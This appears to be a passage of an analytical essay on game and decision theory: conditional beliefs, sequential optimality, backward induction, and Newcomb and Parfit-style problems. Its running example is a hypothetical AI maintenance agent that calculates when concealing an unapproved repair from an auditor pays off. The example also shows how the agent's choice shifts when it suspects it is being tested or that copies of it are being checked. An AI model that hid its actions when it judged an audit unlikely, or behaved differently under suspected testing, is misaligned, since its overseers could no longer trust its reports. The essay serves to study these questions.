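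They use this to prove an extension lemma: if an agent's beliefs at the histories that one strategy allows are forward consistent, some complete CPS agrees with all of them. In the simplest form of the construction, they list the agent's existing beliefs so that each belief given an event comes before those given smaller events inside it. For any new event, they take the first listed belief that gives it positive probability and condition that belief on the event in the ordinary way. If there is none, they use the belief from another complete CPS, chosen in advance.

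If the agent plans to run the valve–motor test, its list of beliefs starts with the initial certainty that the pump is sound. The second belief, held if the lamp lights, gives the valve 2/3 and the motor 1/3. The third, held if the lamp stays dark, is again certainty that the pump is sound. The first belief gives "motor or seal" probability zero, but the second gives the motor 1/3 and the seal zero, so given that event the agent would be certain of the motor. Given "valve or seal", it would be certain of the valve. These answers are more extreme than 2:1 and 4:1, but they are coherent. Their coherence depends on deriving them from the same list. De Vito points out, for a related problem, that extending each measure of a CPS separately may violate the chain rule.

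The choice among the three requirements therefore does not affect which plans an agent could have reason to follow. Any plan that is best at all the histories it allows under some forward-consistent beliefs is also best at those histories under some complete CPS. Battigalli and colleagues show that this also holds when players reason about each other's rationality, so a theorist who only wants to predict what players will do can use whichever requirement is most convenient.

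Forward consistency is not enough for a designer who cares about excluded histories, because a full strategy specifies actions at histories that belong to different plans. Suppose the agent always replaces the part it considers strictly more likely to be faulty. With the cyclic beliefs, it would replace the valve after the first test, the motor after the second and the seal after the third. Each choice makes sense by itself, and forward consistency allows all three in one strategy, but no complete CPS does.

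Coherence also matters if the designer specifies what the agent believes after a particular surprise. Battigalli and colleagues consider a version of Isa's game in which, if she goes Left and Joe continues, she must be certain that he will make a particular move next. Under standard consistency, that certainty carries over to the history where she went Right and determines what she does there. Under forward consistency, the certainty doesn't carry over, so she could choose differently. Restrictions on initial beliefs alone don't produce such differences.

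### Whether to require completeness

A complete CPS specifies what an agent would believe if it learned only that D is true, for every event D that could be true. This includes events that none of the three tests can reveal, such as "the fault is in the valve, the motor or the seal". Ten possibilities make 1,023 nonempty events. Completeness is somewhat less demanding than this number suggests, because the beliefs given each of the 45 pairs of possibilities determine all the others. Battigalli and colleagues nevertheless associate completeness with a fully introspective player.

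They also reply to this worry that coherence need not result from conscious calculation, and could instead be a "wired-in" property of the way an agent forms beliefs. For example, a program that stores an ordered list of theories and updates from the first one that fits the evidence is completely consistent, even though it never reasons about its own beliefs. If a programmer instead wrote a separate rule for each of the three tests, the program might well contain the cycle. A program's completeness therefore depends on how it stores and computes its beliefs, and can require very little computation.

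A different question is what an agent loses without completeness. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one at a time but that together leave it worse off. In Catonini and Lanzani's example, Larry wants to watch the New Year's fireworks, which could be at the square, the marina or the park. He takes whichever of three buses comes first and is equally likely to end up at each place. If there are no fireworks where he gets off, he gives one of the other two places a probability of 3/4: the square if he is at the marina, the park if he is at the square, and the marina if he is at the park.

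A bookmaker offers Larry a bet that pays 9 if the fireworks are at the place he favours and costs him 10 if they are at the other. Larry values the bet at 3/4 × 9 − 1/4 × 10 = 4.25, so he accepts. Wherever the fireworks are, he would win 9 at one of the two wrong places, lose 10 at the other, and have no bet at the right one, so on average he loses a third of a unit.

Catonini and Lanzani prove that this holds in general. Forward consistency is necessary and sufficient to protect an agent from bets that can lose but never gain, whatever course events take. Complete consistency is necessary and sufficient to protect it from bets that can lose but never gain *on average*, averaging over the situations the agent might have ended up in, given the true state of the world.

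The argument is weaker for an agent that keeps to one plan. If an agent with the cyclic beliefs always runs the valve–motor test, it never meets the bets that go with the other two tests, and it loses nothing as long as it is right that the pump is sound. Actual losses arise when agents end up at different histories. Catonini and Lanzani suggest thinking of a population whose members face different contingencies, which resembles a fleet of copies of one program. If operators assign the three tests at random and some pumps do have faults, the fleet's owner bears the average loss.

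Even then, the losses depend on the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that such arguments assume a link between an agent's degrees of belief and the bets it would take. Suppose the agents only replace parts, and every right repair is worth the same. For any fault, two of the three tests light the lamp, and agents with the cyclic beliefs make the right repair after one of those two. Agents with odds of 4:2:1 make the right repair after both if the valve is at fault, after one if the motor is, and after neither if the seal is. So which set of beliefs does better depends on the fault. There are always some stakes at which incoherent beliefs lose on average, but an agent may never face them in its ordinary work.

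### Many coherent answers

Completeness gives the agent coherent beliefs at every history, but it does not determine what those beliefs are. Odds of 4:2:1 and 1:2:4 for valve, motor and seal are both coherent, so the bookmaker cannot exploit an agent with either set. Similarly, two maintenance agents could have complete CPSs and be certain that nobody will open the repair log, yet disagree about how likely it is that somebody who does open it is the auditor. If one assigns this a probability of 1/11 and the other 1/4, the first would conceal and the second would report.

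Game theorists often add principles that narrow the range of possible beliefs. A player strongly believes something if she is certain of it from the start and remains certain unless her observations contradict it. Players who strongly believe that the others are rational look for a sensible purpose behind a surprising move. Another approach lets players treat the surprising move as a mistake and still expect sensible behaviour afterwards. These principles can lead to different beliefs, and Battigalli and colleagues show that both are compatible with complete consistency.

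Neither principle helps much with the repair log, because an auditor and a technician could both have sensible reasons to open it, and either could have opened it by mistake. The maintenance agent still needs a probability for each, which has to come from its designer, its training, or evidence about who opens repair logs.

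## Choosing well after departing from one's own plan

Suppose the agent does have all the probabilities it needs. It might then seem that nothing about its conduct is left open, since a rational agent with complete conditional beliefs can work out the best action wherever it finds itself. This argument depends on four premises:

1. The agent has a belief about everyone else at every history, including the excluded ones.
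2. Given those beliefs, some full strategy is best at every history at once.
3. No history has two equally good actions.
4. A rational agent would take the best action at every history, even one that it could reach only by departing from its own plan.

A complete CPS satisfies the first premise by definition, although it doesn't determine what the beliefs are. The other three need closer examination.

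### Two standards of optimality

An agent that follows a strategy never reaches the histories it excludes, so the strategy has no expected payoff there in the ordinary sense, and it is unclear what it means for the strategy to be best there. Battigalli and colleagues change the strategy's earlier choices so that they lead to the excluded history, and leave all its other choices as they were. They then compare the modified strategy with every other strategy that leads to the same history, using the agent's belief at that history.

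A strategy is sequentially optimal if it is best in this comparison at every history. It is weakly sequentially optimal if it is best at every history it allows, where no modification is needed.

At q = 0.1, the designer's strategy for the maintenance agent, "Ask; if you have proceeded, Report", allows only one history at which the agent chooses, the start. Asking is worth 3 there and nothing else is worth more than 1.4, so the strategy is weakly sequentially optimal. To test it at the position after Proceed, we replace Ask with Proceed and keep the rest. This gives "Proceed, then Report", which is worth 1, while "Proceed, then Conceal" is worth 1.4, so the designer's strategy isn't sequentially optimal. Only "Ask; if you have proceeded, Conceal" passes the test at both histories.

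The agent's choice at the excluded history is therefore fixed and, as with folding back, it is the one the designer wanted to prevent.

### Whether a best strategy exists

Folding back always produces a strategy in a finite game, but it guarantees only that the strategy is one-step optimal. This means that the agent cannot gain at any history by changing its action there and keeping its later ones. Sequential optimality also rules out gains from changing several actions together.

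Battigalli and colleagues give an example in which a strategy has one of these properties but not the other. Isa can stop at once for 2 or go on. If she goes on, she can stop for 1 or go on again, and then Joe makes a move that gives her either 4 or 0. Suppose she initially thinks Joe will choose the move that gives her 4 with probability 0.6, but after going on once she would lower this to 0.2, although Joe has done nothing in the meantime. At the start, going on twice is worth 2.4, more than the 2 she gets by stopping. After going on once, however, going on again would be worth only 0.8, so she would stop for 1. If she foresees this, she stops at the start and gets 2. Folding back gives this strategy, but it is not the best one by her initial beliefs, and no strategy is best at both points.

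Isa's beliefs violate the chain rule. Andrés Perea proved in 2002 that if an agent's beliefs are forward consistent, a strategy is sequentially optimal exactly when it is one-step optimal. This is the one-step deviation principle. Folding back always finds a one-step optimal strategy, so a sequentially optimal strategy exists for any forward-consistent beliefs if the game is finite and the agent has perfect recall.

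Forward consistency is enough, even though it is a weak requirement. In the other game with Isa and Joe, where Isa opens with Left or Right, it allows her to expect different things from Joe at two histories where she has learned the same thing about him. This can happen only if the histories follow different actions of hers and a move by Joe that she had ruled out. Her choice at one history has no effect on the other. Neither choice affects the value of her opening move, because she gives both histories probability zero when she makes it.

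The second premise therefore holds, and it doesn't even require a complete CPS.

### Same behaviour, different entries

Battigalli and colleagues show that forward planning and folding back support the same behaviour. This result relies on a lemma that, under forward-consistent beliefs, a strategy is weakly sequentially optimal exactly when it is realization-equivalent to some sequentially optimal strategy.

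The harder direction has a short proof. Given a weakly sequentially optimal strategy s and any sequentially optimal strategy t, we can build a third strategy that follows s at the histories s allows and t at all the others. At the histories s allows, the new strategy does as well as s, because its payoff there depends only on choices the two share. If s excludes a history, it also excludes all the agent's later histories, so from there on the new strategy is the same as t, which is optimal. The new strategy is therefore sequentially optimal and makes the same choices as s at every history s allows.

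For the maintenance agent at q = 0.1, this construction keeps the designer's choice of Ask but replaces Report with Conceal. This change would make the strategy more rational by the stricter standard without changing its logs.

Game theorists who want to predict play can therefore use the weaker standard, even when the players reason about one another. Strong rationalizability eliminates strategies in rounds. The first round keeps the strategies that are weakly sequentially optimal under some beliefs. Each later round keeps those that are optimal for a player who believes the others have done as many earlier rounds of reasoning as their observed moves allow. Battigalli and colleagues prove that every round gives the same result whether beliefs must satisfy forward, standard or complete consistency.

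The game in which Isa opens with Left or Right illustrates this. She and Joe receive the same payoff. If Joe quits, each gets 6, or slightly more if Isa went Right. If he continues, Isa can end the game, which gives each of them 2 after Left or 4 after Right, or she can let Joe choose between two final moves. Joe makes that choice without knowing how she opened. One move gives each of them 5 after Left and 0 after Right, and the other gives 0 after Left and 8 after Right.

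Joe can get more than 6 by continuing only if he ends up with the 8, so the first round eliminates his plan to continue and then pick the other final move. In the second round, Isa infers that if Joe continues he is aiming for the 8, so her only remaining plan is to go Right and let him pick. In the third round, Joe continues. The procedure never uses the belief Isa would have held if she had gone Left and Joe had continued, so the result is the same however strictly that belief has to cohere with the others.

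Although the procedure attributes considerable reasoning to the players, it does not depend on what a player would do at histories her own plan rules out.

### Ties and surprises

The premise that no two actions are equally good fails at q = 1/6. Ties seem unlikely when payoffs depend on a probability that could take any value, but they are common when payoffs can take only a few values. If the maintenance agent received a payoff of 1 for a finished repair and 0 otherwise, it would be indifferent between Report and Conceal after every repair, whatever q is.

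A surprise about someone else leaves the choice open in a different way. For each of the two agents that disagreed about who had opened the repair log, its own beliefs determine its choice. But both sets of beliefs are coherent, so we cannot predict an agent's choice just from knowing that it is rational and has a complete CPS.

By contrast, the agent's choice after its own lapse seemed settled because it learned nothing about the auditor from the lapse. That reasoning was based only on the agent's beliefs about others.

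### When the plan is itself a belief

An agent may also have beliefs about what it will do. In *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, Battigalli and De Vito (2021) give each player conditional beliefs about everyone's behaviour, including their own, and treat the beliefs about their own behaviour as the player's plan. What the player would actually do at each history is separate from the plan and may differ from it.

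If the maintenance agent plans to ask, it now gives Proceed probability zero, so the chain rule no longer constrains the probability of an audit given Proceed. The agent could assign a 10% probability to an audit while it expects to ask, then become certain of one after proceeding.

A complete CPS still allows this freedom. An agent's first theory could be that it asks and that audits have a probability of 0.1. Its second theory, which it uses only if it finds that it has proceeded, could combine Proceed with any audit probability. Together, these theories form a complete CPS.

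Battigalli and De Vito rule this out with a further assumption, which they call independence. It requires a player's beliefs to be the product of two separate CPSs, one about the player's own behaviour and one about the others. A player learns the same thing about the others from two histories that differ only in the player's own actions, and so must hold the same beliefs about them at both. With this assumption, q is again 0.1 after Proceed and the agent conceals.

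They treat independence as a precondition for rationality, and show what can go wrong without it. Ann can stay out or go in, and if she goes in, she and Bob each choose between a Chopin concert and a Mozart concert. They want to meet, and Ann would prefer to meet at the Chopin. At the start she thinks the probability that Bob will choose Chopin is above 3/4, but after going in she would think it was below 1/3. She foresees that she would then choose Mozart, so she stays out, although by her present beliefs she would do better to go in and choose Chopin. As in the example where Isa changed her mind about Joe for no reason, no plan is best both at the start and after going in.

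This is a good reason for an agent to want independent beliefs when its own action carries no information about others. It is a weaker reason when the action does carry information, for instance because a single software fault could both trigger a repair and alert the auditor. An agent that ignored this connection would have consistent but wrong beliefs. The rules of probability alone don't guarantee that q carries over, so a designer who relies on it has to check how the program and the audits are related.

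### Doing what one planned

Battigalli and De Vito's framework separates plans from behaviour, so they can define rationality as optimal planning combined with consistency. A player plans optimally if they have independent beliefs and expect to take only the best actions at every history, as found by folding back. A player is consistent if their behaviour agrees with their plan at every history.

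This definition is stricter than material consistency, which applies only to histories that actually occur. An agent might always ask for approval before making a repair and predict that it would report an unapproved one, when in fact it would conceal it. Under the stricter definition, this agent is inconsistent and therefore irrational, even if it never makes an unapproved repair.

At q = 0.1, concealing is worth more, so the agent's prediction would also be a failure of optimal planning. An agent that planned optimally would expect to conceal and would do so. If the designer asked it in advance what it would do and it answered truthfully, it would say that it would conceal.

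An agent that plans to ask but proceeds has departed from its plan. It can still be consistent from that point on, if everything it does afterwards agrees with what it planned for such a case. Battigalli and De Vito use this idea to describe how players interpret one another. A player believes in continuation consistency if, after any history, the player is certain that the *others* will follow their plans from then on, however often they have departed from them before. They prove that if it is common belief at every history that players plan optimally and believe in continuation consistency, then all players plan according to backward induction, which is folding back applied to everyone at once. (The result holds for games in which players move one at a time, see all earlier moves and have no relevant ties.)

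The condition concerns other players, but optimal planning has a similar effect on an agent's expectations about itself. An optimal plan contains only best actions, even for histories after the agent has departed from it, so the agent never expects to make a second mistake that leaves it worse off.

Alternatively, a player can explain a surprising move as part of a plan that makes sense. In another of their examples, Ann and Bob take turns to leave or go in, with two turns each. Ann gets 2 by leaving at once and can get 3 only if Bob goes in at his last turn, which he has no reason to do. She leaves at once under both ways of reasoning, but what Bob would do if she went in depends on how he explains her move. If he thinks she slipped, he expects her to leave at her next turn, so he leaves first. If he thinks she went in on purpose, he concludes that she is naively hoping for the 3 and will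 go in again, so he goes in too and leaves at his last turn.

### What an agent can infer from its own departure

An agent that finds it has done something it didn't plan faces a similar question about itself. Battigalli and De Vito largely exclude this question by assuming that players know how they themselves think and that every move becomes common knowledge as soon as it occurs. Those assumptions may not hold for an agent that works across many sessions from written notes. The numbers below are invented to show how much the agent's interpretation of its unplanned action could matter.

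Suppose the agent concludes that it made a single slip, such as calling the wrong tool, and that slips are unrelated to audits. Then q remains 0.1 and the agent conceals. It might also expect that it could slip again and, with probability r, do the opposite of what it intends. Intending to conceal then beats intending to report by (1 − 2r)(1 − 6q). As long as r is below one half, the chance of another slip reduces this advantage but doesn't reverse it.

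The agent might instead conclude that it followed a different plan for a reason it no longer remembers. The reason can't have been inside information about the auditor, because asking is worth more than proceeding whether or not there is an audit. Something else must have been different, such as a burst pipe while the supervisor was unreachable. If audits follow 30% of emergencies, concealing is worth 2 − 6 × 0.3 = 0.2, which is less than reporting is worth, so the agent reports. If the alternative is an ordinary slip, the agent only needs to think an emergency has a probability above 1/3, which raises the chance of an audit above the 1/6 at which reporting becomes better.

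If the agent suspects that somebody altered its notes, the surprise is about someone else's action, and the agent's plan may never have excluded this history. Independence does not help, because it only prevents the agent's own actions from changing its beliefs about others. Suppose tampering leads to an audit half the time and the auditor relies on the same notes. Staying silent is then worth −1, so the agent reports. If the auditor instead inspects the pump and finds that nobody has touched it, the agent has nothing to conceal, and the payoffs of the original example no longer apply.

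Finally, the agent might suspect that it is being tested. If it considers a test a kind of audit, with the same penalty for concealing, then q is 1 during a test and concealing is worth −4.

| What the agent believes happened | Probability of an audit | Report | Conceal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | 0.1 | 1 | 1.4 | Conceal |
| A forgotten emergency | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | Report |
| Altered notes, which the auditor also uses | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | Report |
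| A test | 1 | 1 | −4 | Report |

Even a small suspicion of a test is enough to make the agent report. If the agent assigns probability t to being in a test and otherwise expects an audit with probability 0.1, its total probability of an audit is 0.1 + 0.9t, which exceeds 1/6 when t is above 2/27, or about 7.4%. An agent that put 90% probability on having slipped and 10% on being in a test would report, because concealing would be worth only 0.86.

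The effect depends on what the agent thinks is at stake in a test. If it believed that its actions in a test had no consequences for it, both actions would be worth the same there. Only the case in which it had really slipped would affect its choice, and it would conceal. So two agents with the same payoffs and the same suspicion of a test could choose differently because they have different beliefs about what consequences a test has for them.

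To predict this choice by assuming that the agent is rational, a designer needs to know the probability the agent would assign to each of these explanations, given an event it was certain would not happen. The argument that the agent would keep its original q applies only to the first row of the table.

### Rationality after an irrational move

That leaves the premise that a rational agent would choose well even at a history it could reach only by departing from its own plan. Game theorists have debated a version of this premise with several players for decades, asking whether players must follow backward induction if they are all rational and this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the dispute back at least to Ken Binmore's work in 1987.

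In one game, two players alternately choose whether to take the money on the table or leave it for the other. By backward induction, the first player should take it immediately. To reach this conclusion, she has to consider what the second player would do if she left it, and the usual answer assumes that he would still regard her as rational. But if he knows enough about her reasoning to be certain that a rational first player takes the money, then finding it on the table contradicts something he knew. Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny argued on these grounds that common knowledge of rationality cannot hold at the positions where backward induction depends on it.

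Binmore's line of thought leads to a different objection. A player who sees someone depart from backward induction may reasonably expect further departures. That expectation can change his best move, which can make the original departure worthwhile.

Robert Aumann replied to the impossibility arguments in 1995 with a proof that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction. He judges a player's choice at every position, reached or not, by what the player knows in the actual situation. Even when all the players know that a position will never occur, they can still consider what they would do there.

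Robert Stalnaker instead lets players' knowledge change at positions that do not occur. The encyclopedia illustrates his result with a game by Joseph Halpern. Ann chooses whether to stop or go on, then Bob does, and then Ann does again. Everyone goes on in the backward induction solution, and each player gets 3.

Suppose that Ann stops at once, Bob would stop if he had the chance, and Ann would go on if she reached her second turn. Both know all this. But if Ann went on at her first turn, Bob would no longer be sure what she would do at her second. He could then rationally stop, because she might stop too. Ann knows that he would stop, so she is right to stop first. Each choice is rational given what the player would know when making it, and this is common knowledge, yet they miss the outcome in which both get 3.

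The encyclopedia attributes the difference to logical order. Aumann requires a single state of knowledge that makes the choices at all positions rational, while Stalnaker requires a state that makes the choice rational at each position, and this state can differ between positions. In Stalnaker's framework, reaching an unexpected position changes what the players know, but not what they would go on to do.

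Critics have questioned what kind of "if" Aumann has in mind. He calls his conditionals "substantive" and says they are neither material (true whenever the "if" part is false) nor counterfactual. Perea reads the result in terms of forward-looking rationality, where the players assume at every position that everyone will be rational from then on, whatever happened before. This assumption avoids the contradiction Bicchieri and Reny found, because nobody has to regard the earlier moves as rational. It also excludes Halpern's example, in which Bob thinks Ann might choose irrationally at her second turn.

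According to the encyclopedia, this assumption is acceptable after a single departure but less so when departures are frequent or systematic. A supervisor could reasonably treat one unapproved repair as a slip, but after twenty it would be strange to expect perfect conduct from then on. However, Patricia Rich showed in 2015 that stronger rationality constraints on how players revise their beliefs can restore the full backward-induction strategies.

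Aumann's approach would evaluate the maintenance agent's choice using the beliefs the agent has while it expects to ask, so concealing is the rational choice at q = 0.1. Stalnaker's would use the beliefs the agent would have after proceeding. If it would then seriously suspect a test, reporting would be rational. The two approaches can therefore give different answers about what a rational agent would do after a lapse, even with the same payoffs and initial beliefs.

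A supervisor who has to predict the agent faces a further difficulty. Proceeding is worse for the agent than asking whether or not there is an audit, so no belief about the auditor could justify it. If she learns of an unapproved repair, she therefore has direct evidence that the agent doesn't always do what is best by its own payoffs. Battigalli and De Vito point out that a player in her position can keep only part of her original belief that the agent plans well and does what it planned. She might continue to think that it plans well and conclude that it slipped, in which case she should expect it to conceal the repair. Or she might think that it did what it had planned and conclude that it plans badly, in which case she can infer little from its payoffs about what it will do next. Believing in its rationality for as long as possible doesn't settle which part she should keep.

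Sequential optimality thus remains a coherent standard for judging what an agent would do after a lapse. But it is weakest as a prediction in the cases where the designer wants to use it, because the lapse is evidence against the assumption that the agent chooses optimally.

### Rejecting an action only when the beliefs agree

When several beliefs are equally reasonable, a theorist can decline to choose among them, as Milchtaich does. He objects to solutions that rest on one arbitrary belief about an event that is not supposed to happen. His theory rules out an action only if some other action at the same information set does at least as well under *every* belief consistent with the players' strategies.

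To find the consistent beliefs, he looks for the simplest explanations of how the player got there. Each is a collection of departures from the players' strategies that is enough to reach the information set, and no smaller part of the collection would be enough. An explanation with two departures can therefore be as admissible as one with a single departure, provided it needs both. For each explanation, he assumes that those departures occurred and that everyone otherwise kept to their strategies, and he calculates the probabilities in the usual way.

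After an ordinary lapse by the maintenance agent, the only such explanation is that the agent proceeded. The belief about the auditor is q, so at q = 0.1 the theory rules out Report and keeps Conceal. Being agnostic about beliefs doesn't help the designer here, because there is only one belief to consider.

If the agent then finds that somebody has opened the repair log, the two minimal explanations are that it proceeded and either the auditor or the technician opened the log. Concealing is worth −4 if the auditor opened it and 2 if the technician did, while reporting is worth 1 either way. Each action is better than the other under one explanation, so the theory rules out neither.

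Milchtaich compares his solution, agnostic sequential equilibrium, with the sequential equilibrium of David Kreps and Robert Wilson. Theirs requires every player's strategy to be optimal at every information set under *some* system of beliefs that can arise as a limit of small trembles. He proves that his requires optimality under *all* such systems. This is so demanding that some games have no agnostic sequential equilibrium.

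His remedy is to make the solution a set of strategies for each player instead of a single strategy. A strategy may be left out only if some strategy in the set is an adequate substitute for it at every information set, under every admissible belief and whatever the other players do within their own sets. In the repair log example, such a set can require the agent to ask and, if it has proceeded, to conceal when nobody has opened the log, while leaving its action open when somebody has.

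The theory still has content even though it leaves some actions unspecified. Suppose a dollar is equally likely to be in a blue box or a yellow box. A seller knows which and names a price for telling the buyer, who may open only one box. Under perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a standard solution that is more permissive than sequential equilibrium, the seller could earn any amount from nothing to 50 cents. For example, the seller could charge 20 cents because the buyer would take any other price as a sign that the dollar was in the blue box, and would open that box without paying.

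Milchtaich doesn't allow the buyer's strategy to depend on such a belief. If the seller asked for 30 cents and the dollar was in the yellow box, the buyer would do better to pay than to open the blue box or toss a coin. The theory therefore cannot rule out paying 30 cents, and a price of 20 cents is no longer stable. But wherever the dollar is, tossing a coin is better than paying 60 cents, so the theory can rule out paying that price. The only amount the seller can earn is 50 cents.

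Milchtaich acknowledges that the simplest explanation is not always the most convincing. A player who sees one departure may suspect another, unseen one if the two together would have served somebody's interests. Unusually, discarding implausible beliefs can make more solutions possible in his theory, because each strategy then has fewer beliefs to satisfy.

The same approach can be extended to an agent that doubts its own notes. His definition still makes sense without perfect recall, but his theorem that checking single actions is enough assumes perfect recall. Suppose the agent cannot tell whether it proceeded or somebody forged the entry, and audits follow half of all forgeries. Its own lapse and the forgery are then two separate minimal explanations. With the payoffs in the table, concealing is better if the agent lapsed, and reporting is better if the entry was forged. The theory therefore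 no longer rules out the report that the designer wants, but it also allows concealment.

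## Histories excluded by what the agent would do at them

So far, whether the maintenance agent would report or conceal an unapproved repair has mattered only if it makes such a repair. It also matters if somebody can find out beforehand which it would do. Suppose the supervisor copies the program, runs the copy on a transcript in which it has already made a repair without approval, and installs the program only if the copy reports the repair. An agent that would conceal the repair is never installed, no matter how reliably it would have asked for approval. In other cases, what an agent would do at a history even determines whether that history occurs.

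### The transparent boxes

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent chooses between boxes whose contents depend on a prediction of its choice. In a version by Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. With the payoffs given in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), box A contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would take only B. Otherwise she has left B empty. The agent then takes either B alone or both boxes.

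There are two histories at which the agent might have to choose, so it has four full strategies.

| If B is full | If B is empty | Average payoff, 99% accuracy | Payoff, perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take both | $990,010 | $1,000,000 |
| Take B only | Take B only | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take B only | $10,010 | $0 |

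If the predictor is perfect, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing B full never sees it full, so it gets at most $1,000.

Unlike in the cases discussed so far, the agent has no earlier move that could rule out a full box, and the predictor is physically able to fill B for anyone. The history in which B is full is out of reach only because the predictor's rule depends on what the agent would do there. The rule doesn't depend on what the agent would do on seeing B empty, so with a perfect predictor the first two strategies earn the same.

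Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure and a more natural story. An agent is dying in the desert, and it values its survival at $1,000,000. A driver offers it a lift if it will pay her $1,000 in town. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in town, the agent has nothing to gain by paying. If it can foresee this, it cannot honestly promise to pay, and she will probably leave it behind.

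Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems equivalent, and their payoffs differ only by a constant. The hitchhiker gets −$1,000,000 if the driver leaves it behind, −$1,000 if it rides and pays, and $0 if it rides without paying. Adding $1,001,000 to each gives $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. These are the payoffs in the box problem for taking both boxes when B is empty, taking only B when it is full, and taking both when B is full. Many people nevertheless think a rational agent would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect the framing is responsible, since refusing to pay also means betraying someone who saved your life.

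### Responding to a strategy rather than to conduct

The tie between two realization-equivalent strategies, s and t, relied on assigning the same probabilities μ(b) to the others' behaviour b under both strategies. If somebody can read the agent, these probabilities depend on its strategy. The expected payoffs are then the sums over b of μ(b|s)u(s, b) and μ(b|t)u(t, b), which can differ even though u(s, b) = u(t, b) for every b.

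At the waterworks, suppose not being installed is worth 0 to the agent. If the supervisor installs every program, both asking strategies are worth 3, and if she rejects every program, both are worth 0. But if she tests the programs first, the strategy that would report is worth 3 and the strategy that would conceal is worth 0.

Kuhn's theorem still holds. In a larger game that includes the test as an event, the program does act after Proceed, inside the test, and the two strategies no longer lead to the same events.

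With the transparent boxes, holding the others' behaviour fixed gives the wrong ranking rather than a tie. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking B alone, whatever is in B, but agents that would take both if they saw B full earn far less on average.

An ordinary deterrent threat also concerns a history it is meant to prevent, but its effect depends on what others believe. *Self-enforcing agreements and forward induction reasoning* (Catonini, 2019) describes a game in which Ann and Bob each get 3 if they keep to an agreement. If Bob alone breaks it, both move again, and he gets 1 or 2 if Ann chooses U and 5 or 6 if she chooses D. If he expects U, he keeps to the agreement.

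Whether he should expect U depends on what Ann would infer from his breaking the agreement. If he is rational, he can't have believed the threat, so he must have hoped for D. His best follow-up to D is a move called L, which gives him 6 rather than 5. If Ann expects L, U gives her 1 and D gives her 0, so she would carry out her threat and choose U.

Ann's own plan allows the history in which she has to punish Bob, but it doesn't occur because he complies. He acts on what he expects her to do, so he would comply even if she would have chosen D. What she would actually do affects him only if he can find out.

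### If the history occurs anyway

A predictor who is right 99% of the time will sometimes fill box B for an agent that would take both boxes. There are three main views of how an agent should choose when it sees that B is full.

An agent can choose afresh, comparing its present options by its present beliefs. It then takes both boxes, because nothing it does now can empty B. The two standard decision theories agree on this: causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, and evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. Wolfgang Schwarz defends this choice in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) with the example of an agent that can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain it will never face such a situation again. A known disposition to refuse would probably have prevented the blackmail, but it is too late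 for the agent to avoid it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents that reason like this almost never see a full box. They add that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold. If it couldn't see into B, it would take only B and expect $990,000, but if it can see, it expects $11,000. It seems odd for a rational agent to pay to avoid free and accurate information.

Which kind of agent does better depends on the comparison, as Schwarz points out. Among agents that see a full box, those that take both boxes leave with more money. Agents that take only box B do better once we also count how often each kind of agent sees a full box.

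A sophisticated agent makes the same choice in front of the boxes, but it foresees this and looks for a way to prevent it beforehand. In the desert, it might give the driver its bank card or sign an enforceable contract. Before the prediction, it would pay up to $979,010 for a device that forced it to take only B if it saw that B was full. The best argument for sophisticated choice is that the agent relies only on later choices it would really make.

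*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports this with a formal result for agents that cannot rank some of their options. If they make each choice afresh using a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, their later choices agree with their earlier plans, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it. The transparent-box problem violates this condition. Sophisticated agents that use the rule remain consistent even when the condition fails, but their consistency doesn't cause the box to be filled. Yudkowsky and Soares object that binding oneself takes foresight and resources, and an agent that first hears of the problem when it sees the boxes has no chance to bind itself beforehand.

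A resolute agent chooses the plan that is best from the start and keeps to it, even when comparing the options again would favour another. It takes only B and pays the driver. The idea dates back to McClennen's 1990 work. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory implies the same choices here. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an action, it should also be rational to act as if one were bound, which saves the cost of a binding device. The reply, as with the blackmailer, is that by the time the agent acts, it already has whatever its disposition could have brought it.

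Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), applies a similar idea to programs. A program receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data. For each possible output, it considers what would happen, wherever the program runs or someone predicts it, if it returned that output on that input. It returns the output with the best consequences overall. It does not update its probabilities on the input before comparing the outputs.

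The advice is hardest to accept in counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced in the same year. In Dai's version, the agent has $100 and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the predictor is perfect, an agent disposed to pay ends up with 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050 on average, and an agent disposed to refuse ends up with $100. An updateless agent therefore pays on heads, although it has seen how the coin landed and will get nothing in return. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that such advice seems less absurd if we think of it as cooperating with one's past self.

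McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, also describes Dai's improved version, which chooses outputs for all inputs together. Before reading its input, the program calculates an expected utility for every mapping f from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = the sum of M(f, E) × U(E) over all E

E is a way the world might go, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability the program gives E if it implements f. The program finds the best mapping f and returns the output that f assigns to its actual input.

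A mapping for all inputs is a full strategy. Choosing the whole mapping at once still doesn't determine the maintenance agent's entry after Proceed if the agent never slips and nobody reads that entry. If the agent sometimes slips and still nobody reads the entry, the best mapping at q = 0.1 prescribes concealing. The agent has a reason to report only if a reader rewards reporting.

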